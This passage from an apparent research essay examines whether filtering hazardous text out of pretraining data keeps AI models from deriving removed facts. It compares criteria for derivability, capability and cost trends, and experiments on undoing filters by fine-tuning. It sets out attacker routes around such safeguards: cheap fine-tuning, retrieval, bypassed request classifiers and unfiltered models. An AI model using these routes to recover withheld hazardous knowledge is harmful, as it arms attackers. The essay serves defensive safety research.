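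The general proof turns useful information into a key. Suppose a secret consists of the four digits 0110, and a database answers four yes-or-no questions with 1010, which nobody could have predicted. Someone who knows both strings marks each position where they differ with a 1 and each position where they agree with a 0:

0110 compared with 1010 gives 1100

Nobody can learn the secret from the string 1100 alone, because any secret would produce it with some set of answers. But anyone who also has access to the database can compare 1100 with 1010 in the same way and recover 0110. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They concede that the attacker in the proof is "arguably contrived", since somebody who knows the secret has to prepare the extra string. The theorem therefore rules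 out a guarantee against such leaks but doesn't show that they are common.

The same reasoning applies to a filtered corpus. If readers can learn anything from it that they could not have predicted, some innocent-looking piece of outside information could combine with it to reveal a removed fact. Dwork explains that encryption can do better because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. By contrast, honest users of a database receive the same answers as attackers, and everyone who downloads an open-weight model receives the same weights.

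Dwork's solution was to promise less. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a database publishes. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record, and let M be a method of publishing results with some random noise. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

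A classic survey method shows how this works. Each student who is asked about cheating in an exam secretly tosses a coin. After heads, the student answers truthfully. After tails, the student tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who cheated says "yes" with a probability of 3/4, and someone who didn't says "yes" with a probability of 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The survey still produces a useful total. If 350 of 1,000 students say "yes", the best estimate is that

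2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 20%

of them cheated, but no single answer proves anything about the student who gave it.

This guarantee holds against every reasoner, whatever its computing power and outside knowledge. It is the best evidence that a protection can be defined without fixing a reasoner. But it limits only the difference that one record makes, not what people can learn from the database as a whole, so they can still learn Terry Gross's height whether or not she takes part.

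The guarantee also weakens when many records reveal the same thing. With ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, but a hundred records together can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. If each document is a record, a technical fact that a hundred documents state or imply gets almost no protection. A developer who filters hazardous text often wants to hide the kind of general pattern that Dwork designed the method to let through.

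Her comparison is still useful for filtering. A developer can ask how much difference a document makes to a reasoner, instead of whether the reasoner could ever learn what it contains. The journal version of the 1985 cryptography paper offers a way to measure that difference. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, write that a prover should reveal nothing that helps the other party compute anything "much faster than before". The value of a document would then be

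cost saved = cost of reaching the fact without it − cost of reaching the fact with it

where the cost can include computation, working time and experiments.

### The skilled person in patent law

Patent examiners have long compared inventions with what an imaginary worker could do. In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) traces the idea to an 1850 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to uphold a patent on clay doorknobs because an "ordinary mechanic" could have made the improvement.

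Under current US law, nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" before the application's filing date. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) explains that this person is hypothetical and that examiners presume the person knows all the relevant earlier work. To decide how skilled the person is, examiners can consider the problems and existing solutions in the field, how fast it changes, how sophisticated its technology is, and how educated its workers are. The person also has "ordinary creativity" and can combine the teachings of several patents. The standard thus specifies a reasoner, its premises and a date.

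Courts also set a rough limit on how much work the skilled person should have to do. A patent must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, which courts interpret as "without undue experimentation". In the 1988 case *In re Wands*, an appeals court listed eight factors to consider, including how much experimentation is needed, how much guidance the patent gives and how predictable the field is. There is no fixed threshold, and courts may accept a good deal of routine testing.

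The Supreme Court applied this requirement in *Amgen v. Sanofi* in 2023. Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol and claimed all others that work in the same way, which might number in the millions. Its patents also described how to find more by making candidates and testing them. The court ruled unanimously that this was not enough, because it left other scientists to do the research by trial and error. The other antibodies were derivable in principle from Amgen's instructions, but deriving them would have taken more laboratory work than a skilled person could reasonably be expected to do.

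Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* quotes a similar test for deciding who counts as an inventor. An inventor's idea must be definite enough that anyone with ordinary skill could carry it out "without extensive research or experimentation".

AI makes it harder to say what ordinary skill is. If most chemists use AI, the skilled chemist should arguably have it too, and a more capable skilled person would find more inventions obvious. USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the views the agency had received. Some commenters argued that AI can't affect the standard because a machine is not a person. Many others expected it to, and some pointed out that the level of ordinary skill has always risen with new tools. Some warned against assuming that every field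 already uses AI. IPWatchdog's *AI and the Level of Ordinary Skill* (2025) argues that AI tools have already raised the baseline and that the law has to adapt.

The USPTO also raised a problem about premises, because AI can generate enormous numbers of technical documents that no human ever reads, and it is odd to presume that a skilled person knows them. DWW's *US Patent and Trademark Office Requests Comments on Impact of AI* reports that the office also asked how to determine which AI tools are in common use. According to Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person*, officials are keeping the conventional skilled-person standard while they watch for court decisions.

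Perritt thinks patents would survive even if courts replaced the skilled person with a computer that has all the abilities of modern AI. He considers the possibility that AI would then invent everything and nobody could patent any of it because it would all be obvious. But he thinks AI can do methodical experiments like Thomas Edison's and can't have sudden insights like Nikola Tesla's, so inventions that come from such insights would remain hard to predict and therefore not obvious.

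Perritt gives little evidence that AI can't have flashes of insight. Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture counts against his view, because brute force was very unlikely to find it. How an inventor got an idea is also a poor guide to whether others could have reached it. In 1941 the Supreme Court demanded a "flash of creative genius", but in 1952 Congress provided that how someone made an invention does not count against a patent. An examiner therefore has to judge what the skilled person could have done, and can treat a flash of insight as a clue at most.

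Patent law's use of the "skilled person" shows that a reference reasoner can work even if nobody can define it exactly. But patent examiners and courts decide one case at a time, with expert evidence, and judge each as of a fixed past date. A pretraining filter has to process billions of documents automatically, and its developer has to consider future users with better tools.

### Four criteria compared

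These ideas suggest four ways to state a filtering criterion:

- **Ideal reasoner:** remove a fact only if the remaining text leaves it open, so that even a reasoner like Laplace's or Chalmers's could not derive it.
- **Class of reasoners:** remove a fact if no efficient reasoner can derive it from the remaining text.
- **Reference reasoner:** remove a fact if a specified reasoner can't derive it reliably within a specified budget and with specified experimental access.
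- **Cost saved:** remove text that would save a specified reasoner more than a set amount in reaching the fact.

Suppose the remaining text includes the 617-digit number, the automaton's rule, the laws of physics and the boiling points of other alcohols, but nothing about the museum. Let the reference reasoner be a science graduate with a laptop, one day to work and no laboratory. Let the cost criterion remove text that would save more than $1,000 for a similar graduate who can also travel and buy equipment. The criteria then give these results for a text that states the fact:

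| Fact | Ideal reasoner | Efficient reasoners | Graduate with a laptop | Saves over $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of the 617-digit number | Keep | Remove, if factoring is hard | Remove | Remove |
| Colour of one automaton cell after a million steps | Keep | Depends how one measures the question's size | Keep | Keep |
| Boiling point of ethanol, to within 5 °C | Keep | No clear answer | Keep | Keep |
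| Boiling point of ethanol, to within 0.1 °C | Keep | No clear answer | Remove | Keep |
| Museum's catalogue number | Remove | Remove | Remove | Keep if the teapot is on display |

None of the facts get the same result under all four criteria. The ideal reasoner comes closest to a neutral standard, but a developer who uses it still has to choose the premises and precision, and decide whether the reasoner must follow an algorithm. It also gives very little protection, and would keep even the best-protected secret in the table, the prime factors, in the training data.

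A developer who uses a class of reasoners has to choose a type of machine, because a large quantum computer could factor the number efficiently. A less obvious choice is how to measure the size of a question. Running the automaton for n steps means updating about n² cells, which counts as efficient if n is the size of the question. But computer scientists usually measure a question by the length of its description, and the number 1,000,000 has only seven digits. Each extra digit in n multiplies the work by about 100, so by that measure the work grows exponentially, and for some rules nobody knows a faster method. A laptop can run the automaton for a million steps in minutes, but the question can count as easy or hard depending on how its size is measured.

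A reference reasoner makes the choices visible, but a description such as "a science graduate with a laptop" still leaves a lot out. The laptop might run an AI model, and the result could then depend on the harness. Perversely, the rule also removes less text when the reference reasoner is stronger, because that reasoner can derive more, even though the developer is now assuming a more capable attacker. To protect a fact against that attacker, the developer would also have to remove the knowledge that implies it, but the rule only identifies removals that would be wasted.

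Measuring the cost a document saves gives more information than a label, because it can distinguish a document that saves a user ten dollars from one that saves ten million. It also detects hints, such as the 20-bit hint to an 80-bit string, which a filter based on an ideal reasoner would leave in. Levin's measure could express these savings in bits, and a developer could estimate them by giving the same model a problem with and without the document.

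The result still depends on prices, on what equipment the user can get and on what other documents remain. If two documents contain the same recipe, removing either one alone makes no difference, so each scores zero and both stay. The developer therefore has to score documents in groups, and just 50 documents can form about 10¹⁵ different groups.

Of the four criteria, the effort saved is closest to what a developer wants to know, which is how much harder the filter makes things for a user. But the amount of effort depends on who is doing the reasoning, so this criterion also requires fixing a reasoner.

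### Would a ranking be more stable?

Reasoners might disagree about which facts are derivable but agree about which are harder to derive. A developer could then rank the facts once, from easiest to hardest, and change only the cut-off for each reasoner.

A filtering criterion can rank derivations by how long they take without fixing a reasoner, if the reasoners differ only in speed. If two computers run the same methods and one is a thousand times faster, it finishes every derivation in a thousandth of the time, so the order stays the same. The order can change if the reasoners have different measurements, methods or knowledge.

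A chemist with a laboratory but no computer can measure the boiling point of ethanol to a tenth of a degree in an afternoon, but could not run the automaton by hand in a lifetime. A programmer with a computer but no laboratory can run the automaton in minutes, but can't calculate the boiling point that precisely. The two would rank the difficulty of these tasks in opposite order.

The order can also change when the premises are the same and neither reasoner can measure anything. Take an 80-bit string that a quick test can recognise, and the prime factors of the 617-digit number. Standard estimates of the work required are:

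| Task | Ordinary computer | Large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 80-bit string | About 10²⁴ checks | About 10¹² checks |
| Factor the 617-digit number | About 10³⁴ steps | Several billion steps |

On an ordinary computer, finding the string is about ten billion times easier than factoring. A quantum computer can speed up both tasks, but it speeds up factoring so much more that factoring becomes easier.

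The rediscovery tests gave a rougher example with AI systems. Station did slightly better on the game-playing paper than on the one about a language model's outputs, while Codex did much worse on the game-playing paper. With only three runs on each paper, Station's small difference could easily be due to chance.

Rankings can change even when the reasoner stays the same, because there is more than one way to measure what a text is worth. In 1985 Goldwasser and her colleagues proposed a way to count the bits of knowledge in a conversation. By that count, someone who reveals the complete solution to a hard problem half the time, and says nothing the other half, gives away at most one bit, and so does someone who only says whether a solution exists. According to Goldreich and Petrank, Goldwasser and her colleagues dropped the measure from the later version of their paper because they found it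 inadequate.

Goldreich and Petrank compare several replacements. One counts the bits a helper would have to send to do the original speaker's job. Another measures the shortest hint that could do that job if prepared in advance. They construct a conversation in which Alice sends Bob a single bit, so a helper needs to send only one. But no hint of manageable length can replace her, because a hint can't depend on the random choices Bob makes during the conversation. The prime factors of a large number are a hint of manageable length, but a helper would probably have to send many bits to replace them. The factors therefore probably rank above Alice's bit when we count a helper's bits, even though they rank below it when we measure hints.

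A training document is more like a prepared hint, because its author doesn't know what the reader will ask. An expert who answers questions is more like a helper. A ranking that is right for documents may therefore be wrong for a model that can consult an expert.

A developer could rank the facts separately for several quite different reference reasoners, such as a student with a search engine, a chemist with a laboratory and a team of AI agents with a lot of computing power. If all of them find one fact harder to derive than another, that order probably holds for similar reasoners. Where they disagree, the developer has to decide which of them the filter is meant to stop.

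## How does the boundary move as models grow more capable?

Any reference reasoner goes out of date. A developer who tested a filter against the best AI agents of early 2025 would have used much weaker reasoners than users had by the end of 2026. The developer therefore also has to estimate how long reasoners will remain unable to derive a fact, which depends on what prevents them from deriving it now.

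### Four kinds of progress

Cheaper computation lets a reasoner run more steps for the same money, while better search and reasoning let it get by with fewer steps. A model that learns more from the same data picks up patterns that an earlier model would have missed, so it starts a derivation with more premises. Wider experimental access lets a reasoner measure what it can't calculate. Each change helps with some of the running examples and not with others:

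| | Cheaper computation | Better search and reasoning | More learned from the same data | Wider experimental access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of the 617-digit number | Helps, but far too little | Settles it, if a fast method exists | No help | No help |
| Automaton after many steps | Allows longer runs | Helps if the rule has a shortcut | Little help | No help |
| Boiling point of ethanol | Allows more accurate simulations | Gives better approximations | Gives better estimates from other compounds | Settles it |
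| Museum's catalogue number | No help | No help | Helps if neighbouring entries remain | Settles it |

More computation often extends what a reasoner can derive by less than one might expect. The computation needed to run the automaton grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much computation allows a run only ten times as long. In a brute-force search for a secret string, the same increase covers fewer than seven extra bits. Wider experimental access can take much less effort. Getting the catalogue number, for example, may take only an email to the museum.

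### How fast are models improving?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

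If the trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a skilled person a working year of 2,000 hours after

3.6 × log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 22 months

The trend looks fairly solid, but the horizon lengths in hours are much less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

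The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

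Real work also tends to be messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold lag would delay a given ability by about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer. Even so, a filter on a model that people will use for several years has to withstand reasoners much more capable than those available when the model is released.

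### How long would protection last?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

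If a derivation costs C today, an attacker can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the attacker can afford the derivation after

log(C/B) / log r years

For a $1 million derivation and an attacker with $1,000, a 13-fold annual fall gives

log 1,000 / log 13 ≈ 2.7 years

The answer depends heavily on the rate. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023, but the price of any one level of performance falls fastest when AI has only just reached it. Roodman and Bye also estimate that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing itself. Since these are compound rates, computing gets cheaper by a factor of only about 13^(1/6), or 1.5, each year. The same calculation then gives:

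| What the cost follows | Fall each year | Years from $1 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A level of performance AI has just reached | 75-fold | 1.6 |
| The average for the five benchmarks | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| A level AI reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 4.5 |
| The price of computing alone | 1.5-fold | 17 |

In practice, the fall in cost would slow from the first rate towards the third. If it slowed evenly over two years and then stayed at 4.7-fold, the cost of a derivation that models had only just managed would still drop below $1,000 after about 2.7 years.

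None of this applies directly to a derivation that no model can do yet, because a benchmark price exists only once some model reaches the score. The price also excludes the cost of checking an answer. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article argued that in open-ended work, the cost of retries and human checks would fall much more slowly.

A brute-force search gets cheaper only as computing does. It gains nothing from several other causes of the 13-fold fall, such as better-trained models and competition between AI companies. Factoring the 617-digit number takes about 10³⁴ steps by the standard estimate, so if we suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁸ steps, it would cost about $10¹⁶. That cost would take around 74 years to reach $1,000 if computing prices fell 1.5-fold a year, but only 12 years at 13-fold. A developer who applied the benchmark rate to every problem would expect the $1,000 factorization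 about 62 years too early. A better factoring algorithm or a large quantum computer could shorten the wait, but nobody can predict such a breakthrough's date from a price trend.

The formula has no starting value for the compute required to derive missing information, such as the museum's catalogue number, because no amount of computing supplies that information.

### Checkable and open-ended problems

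Models have improved fastest on problems where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links this to reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct answers, and warns that abilities harder to verify may not have sped up as much. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task.

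According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models in their newest tests to design new evaluations of AI, and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If the gap lasts, filters should protect a fact for longer when checking it requires a laboratory experiment than when a program can check it, provided the model can't get someone to do the experiment.

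However, the gap may offer less protection than METR's results suggest. Models are bad at choosing worthwhile questions, as the rediscovery tests also showed, but someone who wants a particular effect has already chosen the question. The remaining work is finding a method and testing it, which is closer to what models do well.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's abilities. That is plausible for hospitals and governments, which have to retrain staff and rewrite rules. It is less reassuring about misuse by one person, who doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt. But that person may still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which an easier derivation doesn't provide.

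### What users can add after release

After a filtered model is released, users can keep improving the reasoner by fine-tuning the model, paying for laboratory work, or adding tools, helper models and retrieved text. The combined system can get better every month even if nobody changes the model's weights.

An attacker needs only the cheapest of these routes. Suppose that deriving a removed fact costs $1 million, measuring it in a laboratory costs $50,000, and fine-tuning the model on published text containing the fact costs $80, which is what researchers spent to restore a filtered protein model. The filter then adds $80 to the attacker's costs, however quickly derivation gets cheaper. If no such text is available, the laboratory is the cheapest route at first. If the cost of derivation falls 13-fold a year, derivation becomes cheaper than the laboratory after about 14 months.

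How hard a fact is to derive therefore matters most when an attacker can't look it up. For facts in published papers or on websites, the developer should worry more about retrieval and fine-tuning.

Developers have much more control over these routes if they host a model on their own computers. They can refuse to fine-tune it on certain subjects, limit its tools, watch for suspicious requests and withdraw it if a judgement about derivability turns out to be wrong. They can also release a filtered version to the public and a complete one to vetted users. Rathi and Radford think this would be fairly cheap, because filtering has most of its effect early in training and a developer could therefore train the filtered model on the removed material later, without starting again.

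Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways to get past even the classifiers that companies use to screen requests and answers, and that these ways take few resources. But a company can fix such a weakness in a hosted system once it discovers it, which it can't do for downloaded copies. Their filter therefore has to work against every tool and training method invented while people still use those copies.

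### Making removed knowledge harder to relearn

Researchers can measure resistance to fine-tuning directly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, count how much text an attacker has to train a model on before it regains removed knowledge. They also tried to increase that amount by making the model actively worse at the removed subject while it was still learning everything else. Their stand-in for hazardous knowledge was medicine, and the procedure was as follows:

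1. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and the developer removes the most medical ones, which contain 20% of all the tokens.
2. The model trains on the remaining documents in the usual way.
3. After every 50 training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. This makes it worse at predicting them.
4. After training, an attacker fine-tunes the model on biomedical articles until it predicts such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

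Glarou and Jaggi compared DETER with filtering whole documents and with Rathi and Radford's token filtering, which removes medical words and phrases from within documents. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method, on the document-filtered models after training. The attacker needed these amounts of text, in millions of tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
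|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER multiplied the amount of text an attacker needed by about 3 in the smallest model and about 20 in the largest, with the multiple growing at each step up in size. It did little harm to the largest model's general knowledge.

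The absolute amounts are still tiny. At about three quarters of a word per token, 0.10 million tokens is one short book and 2.09 million is about twenty. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could train on the twenty books in about half a minute. Finding that much text is easy for widely published knowledge like medicine, but it could be a serious obstacle for a subject on which little has been written.

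DETER's advantage was also smaller on medical questions than on the prediction of medical text. By the end of the longest attacks, models trained with DETER answered the questions at least as well as token-filtered ones. Every method failed within the amount of fine-tuning that Glarou and Jaggi allowed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3,000 times as many parameters as their largest model, and they do not claim that the trend extends to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

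### Does filtering work better or worse on larger models?

The table's document-filtering column shows a less encouraging trend. As the models grew ninefold, the text needed to undo the filter fell from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. Because the larger models had also read nine times as much text during pretraining, the amount fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining text. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover.

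They also found that filtering sets large models back more than small ones, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. This is compatible with large models learning faster from the missing text once they get it, because the two results measure different things. The headline 7,000-fold slowdown applies only to token filtering. The slowdown was about 30-fold when whole documents were removed, as they were in the two main filtering experiments.

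Numbers from different experiments are hard to combine. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from the Wikipedia articles they used to train a 254-million-parameter model. Undoing the filter took 85 million tokens or more, about 700 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi needed with a model of similar size. The two groups used different subjects, training text and attacks, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's best training settings. A developer can't judge a filter's strength from either figure without knowing how much effort an attacker will make.

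Filters also miss some documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien's biology classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, which leaves 2% of them in the data. A model that learns more from each example could learn a lot from these documents, even if a weak model may learn little. Rathi and Radford recall an early case in which OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally quoted French, and the model picked up some basic French.

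Shilov and colleagues measured this weakness by trying to keep a small model from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model's Spanish improved sharply. They then set aside part of the network to learn Spanish and deleted that part after training. Many of the unlabelled Spanish stories also trained that part, so missed stories undermined this method much less than they undermined filtering. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew, but the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

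### Does filtering only buy time?

People who expect filtering to lose its value think these leaks will matter more in larger models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then works worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a removed subject from the few documents the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. O'Brien goes further and forecasts that aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve. Neither outcome requires the model to derive anything from first principles, though better reasoning would make both more likely.

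The largest model in Rathi and Radford's experiments had 1.8 billion parameters, and they found no sign of a turn. The best open-weight models are more than a thousand times larger. The turn could lie anywhere in between, or there might not be one, and predicting either outcome from these experiments would be a guess.

Filtering can be useful even if it only works temporarily. A delay of two or three years could give software companies time to repair a flaw or health agencies time to prepare a treatment. A filter can also deter people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model or judge its answers, even if it hardly slows an expert. In Rathi and Radford's tests, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than unfiltered models, so filtering doesn't necessarily interfere with other safeguards.

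Rathi and Radford give another reason filtering may stay useful even if models can get around it. A model that remembers a recipe can state it in one line, but a model that has to work it out must write out a lot of reasoning first. A company hosting the model can stop that reasoning before it reaches an answer, but it can't do this for downloaded models, for which developers most need the filter.

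How long a filter on a downloadable model delays an attacker also depends on other developers. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without a filter a month later, the attacker can use that one instead. Even a weaker unfiltered model may be enough, because the attacker can ask it for the missing facts and use the filtered one for the difficult reasoning.
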